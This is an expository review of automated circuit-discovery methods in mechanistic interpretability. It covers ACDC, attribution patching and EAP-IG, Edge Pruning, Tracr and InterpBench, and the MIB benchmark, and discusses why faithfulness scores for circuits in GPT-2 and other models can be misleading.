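Hanna and colleagues could not fully explain how the model compares years. They found no single neuron in MLP 10 that performs the comparison, although the ten most important neurons roughly perform it when their outputs are summed. The vectors entering the MLP blocks lie along a curve in order of start year, but removing the dimensions that hold this order barely affected the model. The blocks may simply have memorised which years follow which.

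The same circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on price ranges. On rising sequences of years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%. GPT-2 small also uses the same circuit where it shouldn't, predicting a later year even when the prompt gives the year a war ended and the model must complete the year it started. The circuit does not explain what triggers the comparison. The experiment could hardly have found the trigger, because the 01 prompts keep the wording "from the year ... to the year", which a component might recognise.

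### How ACDC prunes the graph

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide work of this kind into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour with prompts and a metric, choose the units of the graph, and then patch repeatedly to strip away whatever the behaviour does not need. ACDC automates the third step:

1. Begin with the whole graph and order its nodes from the output back to the input.
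2. At the current node, take one incoming edge and replace its value with the value from the corrupted prompt. Leave all earlier deletions in place.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned graph, averaged over the prompts. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node, until the search reaches the input.

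The rule for deleting an edge is

D(model, graph without the edge) − D(model, current graph) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.01 and the current divergence is 0.020. ACDC removes an edge if cutting it raises the divergence to 0.024, but keeps the next edge if cutting that one raises the divergence from 0.024 to 0.050. Many small increases can therefore add up, and the result can depend on the order in which ACDC visits the edges, as Conmy and colleagues found on one task. ACDC can also miss redundant components. In a toy model where either of two heads is enough to produce the output, it deleted the first head it visited and kept the second, although both belong to the mechanism.

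On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in Conmy and colleagues' version of the hand-made circuit, and they covered all five of the component types distinguished there. But that version has 262 edges, so ACDC found only 26% of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, overstates the result when it credits ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits" for both Greater-Than and the name task. In Conmy and colleagues' main run on the name task, ACDC found nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had published.

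The figure of 262 also depends on a judgement about which early connections to count. Hanna and colleagues' circuit includes every early connection that helps determine where the middle-layer heads attend. Those connections would have made up more than half of the reference circuit, so Conmy and colleagues included only the ones from early MLP blocks.

### Scoring the search against published circuits

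Each threshold gives one circuit, and a researcher could pick the threshold that looks best. Conmy and colleagues therefore ran ACDC at many thresholds and treated each run as classifying edges as inside or outside the reference circuit. The true-positive rate is the share of reference edges that the run keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Plotting the first against the second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing.

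They compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components, and with a method that ranks components by gradient-based importance. The areas under the curves for edges were:

| Task | Metric used in the search | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Importance ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
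| Name task | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Name task | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

ACDC ranks first on both tasks when it uses KL divergence and last on both when it uses the task's own metric. The 0.461 is partly due to the scoring, because Conmy and colleagues joined the points of each curve pessimistically, but they scored the other methods the same way. Yet the run that produced the 68 edges used probability difference, the metric with the worst result in the table. Apparently a single threshold can give a clean circuit even when the method does badly over the whole range of thresholds.

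An area of 0.853 is also less impressive when nearly every edge lies outside the circuit. The reference circuit contains 262 of the 32,000 edges, so a false-positive rate of 1% would add more than 300 wrong edges, more than the circuit itself contains.

ACDC is particularly weak at finding components that work against the right answer. When it used the logit difference as its metric, it never found the negative name movers, because removing them raises the score. It should detect them when it uses the KL divergence, since removing them changes the model's predictions, but it recovered them only at very low thresholds. One such run kept 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Conmy and colleagues call these heads extraneous, but their absence from the reference circuit is not enough to establish that.

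Conmy and colleagues also ran a control that needs no reference circuit. They shuffled parts of the weights in a small two-layer model, which destroyed its ability to continue repeated sequences but left the size of its activations roughly the same. They then searched this "reset" network for a subgraph that reproduced the original model's predictions. A method that succeeds there is probably fitting a circuit to a mechanism the network doesn't have. All the methods did clearly better on the trained network. But both rival methods could partly fit the reset network when they replaced activations with zeros, and subnetwork probing could also do so to some extent with corrupted activations. This counts in ACDC's favour, but a method can pass the control and still choose the wrong edges in a network that can perform the task.

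### Replacing patches with gradients

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) as a faster alternative to ACDC. It relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric changes when an activation changes slightly, and scores an edge by

score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric at the clean activation

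where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose that an edge carries just two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, and that the gradient is (0.4, 0.2). The score is

(−1.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.2) = −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5

so EAP predicts that patching this edge would lower the metric by 0.5. The method computes such a score for every edge, averages it over the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values. Negative components can therefore survive.

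Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on Greater-Than, the name task and a task about completing Python documentation. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of the three. On the documentation task, its scores matched the results of real patching only weakly (R² = 0.27), and it tended to predict effects about twice as large as the real ones. Choosing edges only requires a roughly correct ranking, so a good overlap with published circuits is poor evidence that a method measures causal effects accurately. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction for such errors.

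A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of one point. If the metric has levelled off at the clean activation, a small change does nothing and EAP gives the edge a score of zero, even when the full change to the corrupted value would ruin the answer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with EAP-IG, which combines EAP with an older technique called integrated gradients. It blends the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions and averages the gradients:

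score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · average gradient along the path between the two inputs

For example, suppose the metric equals an activation z up to z = 1 and stays at 1 above that. The clean value is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, so actually patching z lowers the metric from 1 to 0. The gradient at z = 2 is zero, so EAP's score is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. If blending the inputs moves z evenly, EAP-IG with five steps takes gradients at z = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. These gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. The score is (0 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true change of −1.

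Blending also allows the search to use the KL divergence. On the clean prompt, an unpatched model's output matches itself exactly, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. EAP would therefore give every edge a score of zero, but the blended inputs produce nonzero gradients.

Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small and measured faithfulness as the share of performance recovered, counting the model's score on the corrupted prompts as zero. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG's small circuits scored about 0.1 higher than EAP's. The gap was much larger on subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, largely because EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP block. On the name task, both gradient methods levelled off near 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on real patching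 passed 0.8. Averaging the gradients at only the clean and corrupted inputs worked about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from not relying on the clean prompt alone. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) still uses EAP-IG as a leading gradient-based baseline.

All of these comparisons merge token positions, so an edge is either in the circuit at every word or absent from it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) explains that an edge with a score of 100 at one word and −95 at another gets a total of 5 and looks unimportant, while an edge with small effects at many words can look more important than one that is decisive at a single word. On the name task, allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% between different samples of the data. Merging also hides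 how heads carry the year from one position to another in a task like Greater-Than. The position-aware version of EAP scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions, which it scores by estimating the effect of giving a head a corrupted query, key or value from a particular word. On Greater-Than, it matched the faithfulness of ordinary EAP circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges. To handle sentences of different lengths, the method groups words by role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. A language model can write and apply these groupings.

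### Overlap is not faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues (2024) then tested whether a circuit that resembles the reference also behaves like the model. For each task, they took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes found by hand. On Greater-Than, its faithfulness was 51%. The probability difference was 0.81 for the full model and −0.46 for the corrupted model, so 51% corresponds to a difference of only about 0.19. On the name task, the corresponding circuit contained nearly all the published heads, but its faithfulness was 0%, meaning that it favored the right name no more than the corrupted model did.

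This can happen because overlap weights every component equally, while a computation may fail if it lacks one essential connection. A circuit can have the right heads and still cut off their input. Counting nodes also ignores which edges join them.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they ran the circuit for one task on another. They measured overlap by dividing the number of shared nodes by the number of nodes that appear in either circuit. Across pairs of tasks, overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86), mainly because circuits with almost nothing in common failed on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeeded. Intermediate overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category, as in "diamonds, and other gems", had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals,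 but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. This overlap measure can't predict such a difference because it is the same in both directions.

Hanna and colleagues (2024) conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness directly, and *Circuit Fingerprints* does so by scoring circuits over a range of sizes. But *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) finds that faithfulness can rank the worse of two ACDC or EAP circuits higher. Neither score shows what the recovered MLP blocks compute, the question the original Greater-Than study left open.

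### Features inside MLP 10

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, returned to that question by replacing MLP blocks with transcoders. A transcoder feature has an input vector, which determines when it becomes active, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same word is

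activation of the earlier feature × (its output vector · the later feature's input vector)

The first factor depends on the prompt, while the second depends only on the weights and so describes a connection that is the same for every input. For connections that pass through an attention head, the formula also includes the head's attention and the matrices that determine what information the head moves. A patching experiment on a set of prompts can't separate these factors.

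On a single prompt, their method traced the answer to features in MLP 10 that receive information through head 9.1, which agrees with the earlier circuit. They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and examined the MLP 10 features whose activity varied most. They used only the weights to find the early features that connect most strongly to these MLP 10 features through head 9.1. The tokens that most strongly activate those early features included two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The result supports the claim that head 9.1 carries the year, without relying on the prompts that first suggested that claim.

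The more informative finding is that the three features that varied most each respond to start years in a certain range and promote the years that follow it. For instance, one might respond to start years in the thirties and promote the forties onwards. A few features with different ranges could together approximate "greater than". Hanna and colleagues (2023) had already shown that MLP 10 adds up many partial contributions, but the neurons they examined did not suggest such a simple rule. The component-level circuit doesn't show this rule because it contains MLP 10 as a single node.

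Dunefsky and colleagues tested how compact this description is by keeping only the features, or only the neurons, that varied most and setting the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved more of the model's performance than an equal number of neurons. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which promotes all years about equally. After seeing this drop, they decided to also report results without that feature. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original block's performance.

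The range rule is therefore a good but approximate hypothesis about MLP 10, and Dunefsky and colleagues word it cautiously. Their method also takes each head's attention as given, so it can't explain why head 9.1 attends to the year. Deleting a single range feature would be a stronger test of the rule, which predicts errors for start years in that feature's range and few errors elsewhere.

### What a rediscovery test can establish

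ACDC picked 68 edges out of 32,000, and all of them belong to a circuit that people found by months of patching. Luck is not a plausible explanation, so the algorithm can clearly do part of their work. Such tests remain standard. *IBCircuit* (2026) begins its evaluation by testing whether a new method reproduces the published circuits for Greater-Than and the name task. *MechRL* (2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to prune GPT-2 small and reports that, on seven new behaviours, the agent recovered specific heads identified by earlier work. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, checks six algorithms partly by comparing their top heads with those of the name circuit, on the sensible grounds that a subgraph can score well without containing the right components.

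Agreement with a published circuit is weaker evidence that the circuit itself is correct. Conmy and colleagues reused the original Greater-Than study's prompts, its 01 corruption and, in their main run, its metric. If these choices make a researcher miss something, the algorithm will miss it too. The unknown component that recognises the wording of the sentence would be missing from both circuits, and its absence would count as a success in the comparison.

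Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because the score counts every departure from the reference as the algorithm's mistake. For the Python documentation task, the original investigators first described a circuit of eight heads in a small model. ACDC left out three of these heads and added one, head 1.0. According to Conmy and colleagues, two of the missing heads play no real part in the task, and the third has only a supporting role. The original investigators later added head 1.0 to their circuit because it improved performance. Scored against the first published list, ACDC would have lost marks for correctly leaving out two heads and adding head 1.0, while an algorithm that copied the list exactly would have got full marks.

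Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. Syed and colleagues add that comparison with a reference circuit is impossible for tasks nobody has explained yet, which are the tasks automated discovery is meant for.

The description of a reference circuit can also change as later researchers reuse it. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it, by checking for six Greater-Than heads. It calls head 9.1 the "comparison head", although the original study found that the heads carry the year and the MLP blocks do the comparison. DistilGPT-2 lacks the layers that contain four of the six heads, yet the paper reports that the smaller model keeps 87.7% of the circuit's performance. A missing head is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the function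 attributed to that head.

New experiments can settle questions that a comparison with the reference circuit cannot. In one early example, researchers used ACDC without a reference circuit to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". ACDC pointed to an unexpected route through MLP 7 at the word "is". The researchers then checked the attention patterns in ordinary runs of the model and patched the nodes along the route, which gave them evidence that did not depend on ACDC's score.

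## Models built with known circuits

When a search algorithm disagrees with a published circuit, either may be wrong. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) show how uncertain the published circuit for the name task is. They replaced the output of one GPT-2 small component at a time with that component's output on another prompt, and counted how often the model's answer changed. Replacing a component inside the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, but some components outside the circuit had more effect than some of those inside. These averages exclude the first MLP block, which is missing from the usual reference circuit even though replacing its output changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

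One way to get a dependable reference is to choose a circuit first and then build a transformer that implements it. If a search method keeps an edge outside that circuit or drops one inside it, the mismatch is a real error.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP block, and an operation that selects positions and averages a value over them becomes an attention head.

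Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

1. Set is_x to 1 if the token is "x" and to 0 otherwise.
2. At each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average is_x over the selected positions.

On the input "x a c x", the program gives:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

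Tracr represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It then translates each operation into a ready-made MLP block or attention head, assigns these to layers and writes the weights. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. Here the stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for the fraction.

The compiled model has two attention blocks and two MLP blocks, because the architecture alternates between them, but only two of the four are used. The first MLP block computes is_x and the second attention block computes the average. A correct search should return these two blocks and the edges that connect them to each other, to the input and to the output. Returning the first attention block as well would be a false positive.

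Lindner and colleagues say that such models are not necessarily realistic. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they lack layer normalization, a rescaling step found in ordinary transformers. To make the models less tidy, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped features they did not need and stored less important ones in overlapping directions, as researchers believe ordinarily trained networks do. Gupta and colleagues object that the idle components still output exactly zero, so compression does not make those components harder to recognise.

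### Training a model to follow a circuit

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow specified circuits. The specification is a Tracr model for 85 of them and a simplified version of the name circuit for the other. The training method extends interchange intervention training, which assigns each variable in the specification to a part of the new transformer and then makes the same swap in the specification and the transformer.

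In the program above, suppose the first MLP block is assigned to compute is_x. Training runs the transformer on "x a c x" but gives this block the output it had on "c x x a". Making the same swap in the program gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, and the loss penalises the transformer for any difference from those fractions.

This loss never disturbs the parts of the transformer that have no assigned job, so those parts can take over some of the computation while the assigned parts still pass every test. Strict interchange intervention training adds a second loss, which penalises any departure from the correct answer when an unassigned part's output is swapped. If an unassigned head's output is replaced with its output on "c x x a", the transformer must still answer 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. A third loss rewards correct answers when there is no swap. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they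 passed all the swap tests on held-out inputs. Without the second loss, unassigned parts often affected the output.

The resulting weights look much more natural than Tracr's. For the fraction program, the KL divergence between the weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained model was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr model. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on all three kinds of model at a range of thresholds and measured each model's accuracy after ablating the nodes ACDC rejected. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation between these accuracies and those of ordinarily trained models was 0.80 for the strictly trained models and 0.57 for the Tracr models.

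The circuits are less certain than the phrase "ground truth" suggests. The strictness loss allows an unassigned node to affect the output if its contribution is the same for every input. Swapping the node's outputs between inputs or replacing them with their mean reveals almost nothing because both preserve this constant contribution, but setting them to zero removes it. In a model that compares opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median unassigned node changed 75% of the outputs.

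Even the correct circuit can fail a standard faithfulness test. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit for the fraction program, none of the model's answers stayed within 0.05 of the right value, and 84.1% stayed within 0.25, a large error for a number between 0 and 1. On the classification tasks, correct circuits kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. Correct circuits probably fail because training disturbed unassigned parts one at a time, while this test replaces all of them together. For 69 models added later, Gupta and colleagues disturbed several at once, which also makes unassigned parts less likely to act as backups.

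### How the search methods rank

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models, using the area under the ROC curve for edges. The effect size below is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC result is better than a randomly chosen result from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
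| Subnetwork probing, masks on nodes | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing, masks on edges | 0.541 | 0.028 |

ACDC and EAP-IG performed best overall, with no significant difference between them, and plain EAP was clearly the worst. ACDC's advantage over edge-level probing was statistically significant but tiny. On a task that classifies each token's length as odd or even, every method except plain EAP outperformed ACDC.

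These results partly contradict the earlier tests on GPT-2, where plain EAP matched published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. That comparison may be misleading because it relied on the published circuits, but the new models could also distort the results. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these models are very small, possibly because training continued until the models were perfect. Small gradients would handicap EAP and subnetwork probing regardless of how well they find circuits in natural models. However, EAP-IG also relies on gradients, and it did well.

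### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC tests edges one after another, and EAP scores each edge as if all the others were in place. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, optimise all the edges together. Their method freezes the model's weights and gives the edge from component j to component i a mask z between 0 and 1. Component i then receives

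input to i = sum over all earlier j of [z × clean output of j + (1 − z) × corrupted output of j]

When the mask z is 1, the edge carries the clean value, and when z is 0, it carries only the value from the corrupted prompt. If the clean value is 2, the corrupted value is 0 and z is 0.7, the edge carries 1.4. Because z can change gradually, gradient descent can adjust every mask at once. Bhaskar and colleagues keep the outputs of earlier components separate, instead of summing them in the residual stream, so that each component can add up its own selection of them.

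The loss is the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, plus a penalty on the share of edges removed, s, when it differs from a target t:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

The target rises during training, and the method adjusts the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to keep s close to it. Extra masks on whole components help remove many edges quickly. At the end, a threshold rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

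Edge Pruning exactly recovered the circuits of two Tracr programs, the fraction program and one that reverses a list. Bhaskar and colleagues had difficulty choosing the penalty strength for the second program, and solved this by training for 6,000 steps, compared with 720 for the first. It is easier to tell whether such settings are good when the correct circuit is known, which it is not for a natural model.

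On GPT-2 small, they used separate prompts for finding and testing circuits, whereas earlier work had often used the same ones for both. The table shows results for the name task with 30 templates, where each method removed about 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
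| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Bhaskar and colleagues report that choosing between the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning does better than random choice here. Edge Pruning has an advantage on this measure because it minimises divergence, but its circuits also had higher logit differences. The methods were closer on the single-template name task and a pronoun task.

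Edge Pruning's circuits were much more faithful than ACDC's, but their overlap with the hand-made circuits was only slightly higher on the name task and slightly lower on Greater-Than. Runs from 12 random starting points gave circuits of nearly equal size and faithfulness, but any two typically shared only 50–70% of their combined edges. Exact recovery of two compiled circuits therefore does not guarantee that the method will find the same circuit each time in GPT-2.

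Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Given only an instruction, the model was right 82% of the time, and a circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79.25% of the time. With three worked examples in the prompt, the model was right 89.25% of the time, and a circuit of 1,464 edges was right 87.25% of the time. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

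The two circuits share 653 edges, which on their own reach 72.5% and 68.25% accuracy in the two settings. This supports the conclusion that much of the same mechanism operates with and without examples. However, a circuit can be about as accurate as the model and still give different answers on some expressions. The first circuit agreed with the model on 90% of the expressions, while random guessing would agree on about half because there are only two possible answers.

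### A common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues (2025) compare the search methods on shared tasks and models in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit-localization track covers methods for finding important components and edges, and a separate track covers methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. The circuit tasks are the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and include one semi-synthetic model from InterpBench.

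For the natural models there is no known circuit to compare with, so the benchmark uses faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. Let f(k) be the share of the model's performance recovered by a circuit with a fraction k of the edges. *Circuit Fingerprints* describes the two scores as areas:

- integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(k) dk, the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better
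- integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1. Suppose a method's circuits recover 50% of the model's performance over the smaller half of the sizes and 150% over the larger half. The CPR is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, the same as for a method whose circuits match the model at every size. The CMD is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0 for the matching method. A circuit can exceed 100% by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. This improves the CPR but worsens the CMD, so CMD is the better guide to whether a circuit behaves like the model.

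When the benchmark was released, attribution methods such as EAP and EAP-IG and mask-optimization methods such as Edge Pruning performed best on circuit localization. On the other track, sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition built on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight circuit localization methods, and Arad and colleagues credit the gains to combining methods and to regularization, which discourages a method from fitting noise. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined the scores that several methods gave each edge, for example by taking their average or maximum. They also used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for a further method, much as Bhaskar and colleagues had suggested running a fast approximation before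 Edge Pruning. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, entered IPE, a method that looks for entire paths from input to output instead of single edges.

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and researchers still used the benchmark in 2026. *Circuit Fingerprints* reports both scores, but it aims to show that answer tokens carry information about the circuit, not to beat EAP-IG. It leaves GPT-2 small out of the multiple-choice task because that model has no circuit for the task. Better scores on the natural models mean that a method's circuits reproduce the model's performance more closely, but they do not measure how many edges are wrong.

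### From built models to natural ones

Researchers can measure a method's true error rates only on models with specified circuits, and it is unclear how far those rates apply to other models. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will not give faithful results in the largest language models. Their finding about small gradients weakens this argument, since plain EAP may have failed because of how they trained the models. A failure is a good reason for doubt, but researchers need to investigate the cause before they discard the method.

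Success on these models may also not transfer to ordinary ones, because the built circuits stand out more. In InterpBench's model for the name task, replacing the output of the median circuit node changed the answer 99% of the time, and no node outside the circuit did so more than 0.1% of the time. In GPT-2 small, the averages were 2.8% for circuit nodes and 0.9% for other nodes. A method that can separate 99% from 0.1% may still fail when the effects are small and overlap. InterpBench's version of the circuit also has only three kinds of head (duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name mover) and omits the negative and backup heads that cause much of the difficulty in GPT-2.

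Each InterpBench model also performs a single task, so there is only one circuit to find. In a natural model, the circuit found depends on the choice of prompts. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on an equal mixture of two tasks in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and got one circuit that was faithful to both, while the circuit found on either task alone was not. A researcher could not tell from a high faithfulness score on the mixture whether the model has one mechanism or two. People also chose the tasks and programs in InterpBench, and GPT-4 wrote some of the programs, so the benchmark represents procedures that are easy to write down, while training may produce other kinds.

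Exactly recovering a circuit built into a model is good evidence that a method can find the edges that matter when their effects are large and only one route leads to the answer. Researchers can also use InterpBench to test whether a faithfulness score is higher for the correct circuit than for a wrong one.

None of these tests measures what the recovered parts compute. Suppose someone changes the fraction program so that it counts every token except "x". The first MLP block still writes one number per token and the attention head still averages it, so the two compiled models have the same circuit but give different answers. A method that returns every edge correctly would produce the same graph for both. The program specifies what each block computes, so one could check a person's or tool's description of each block against the code. Gupta and colleagues say that InterpBench is not suited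 to judging descriptions in words. AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark for AI agents that explain circuits, covers that task.

In the CodeLlama study, much work remained after the search had found a circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues examined a small region of the circuit for prompts with worked examples and found two connected attention heads. The earlier head attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it, and the later head attends from the next value back to the operator, which suggests that the pair evaluates the expression. The pattern also appears when the left side is a nested expression that the model may not have evaluated yet, so the researchers conjecture that the model guesses its value, continues, and checks the guess later. They say testing this would require further interventions.

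## When the faithfulness score prefers the worse circuit

Faithfulness is a reasonable way to judge circuits in ordinary language models only if better circuits get higher scores. But a circuit's score depends heavily on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the model, and in many pairs compared recently, the circuit that reproduces fewer of the model's answers gets the higher score.

### Six choices behind one score

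Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed how researchers test circuits and identified six choices in every ablation experiment:

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Heads and MLP blocks, neurons, sparse features |
| What to replace | A component's whole output, a single edge, or a path from input to output |
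| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the value from another prompt, random noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Corrupted values in a clean run, or clean values in a corrupted run |
| Where to intervene | On the circuit, or on everything outside it |

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made all six choices in the same way.

The name circuit's score of 87% depends on several of these choices. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as heads joined by particular edges, but tested it by ablating whole heads, so the heads inside the circuit could still exchange signals over connections outside it. Miller and colleagues ablated the excluded edges instead, which is closer to the published claim, and the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit typically separated the two names more widely than the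 full model did. Scores fell when they replaced averages with activations from single prompts, and also when the test did not distinguish between token positions.

The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the name task.

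Scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating the worst cases as well as the average.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. A circuit for completing Python documentation scored much better when they mean-ablated the excluded edges than when they resampled them. Its score fell sharply when the test distinguished between token positions, which suggests that the model does important computation at positions the circuit leaves out. The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Under resampling it got 0% of the answers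 right, because the substituted activations came from prompts about players of a different sport and pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Under mean ablation, even a fully ablated model is right about a third of the time. They do not treat the 0% as a refutation, because the original investigators were looking for where the model recalls the sport, not for a complete circuit.

### How the ablation partly defines the task

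Two scores for the same circuit can differ because they measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr's fraction program. Its attention head uses each token's position, which it receives over an edge directly from the input. Positions are numbered the same way for every input, so resampling preserves this information. The circuit therefore needs the edge only under zero ablation, which removes the information.

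Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, although the search methods they compared all used or approximated resampling. The methods therefore scored lower for leaving out an edge that made no difference under resampling. Miller and colleagues removed this mismatch and adapted two of the three methods to work on edges instead of whole components. All three then perfectly recovered the circuits for this program and for a list-reversing program.

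Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a correct circuit only when the researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric. In the name task, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that context, so it tests only how the model chooses between the names. Researchers who describe a circuit by its edges should ablate edges, and those who specify token positions should ablate by position. For other choices, such as whether to replace activations with averages or resampled values, Miller and colleagues often see no clearly correct answer.

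### Comparing two circuits of the same size

Once researchers have settled on a task and an ablation, they still need the score to rank better circuits above worse ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests this by evaluating each circuit in two ways. The first measure is validation faithfulness,

F = −(average KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's)

which the researchers calculate on 100 prompts with whichever ablation they are studying. The second is held-out answer agreement,

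Q = share of answers on which the circuit and the model agree

which they calculate on 100 other prompts, counting the model's mistakes as answers to reproduce. Q always uses resampling, with three replacement prompts for each test prompt. On Greater-Than, however, Q is the share of predicted years that are later than the start year, so there it measures accuracy and not agreement with the model.

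The researchers call a pair of circuits misranked if one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F. They compare only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit might do better simply by keeping more of the model.

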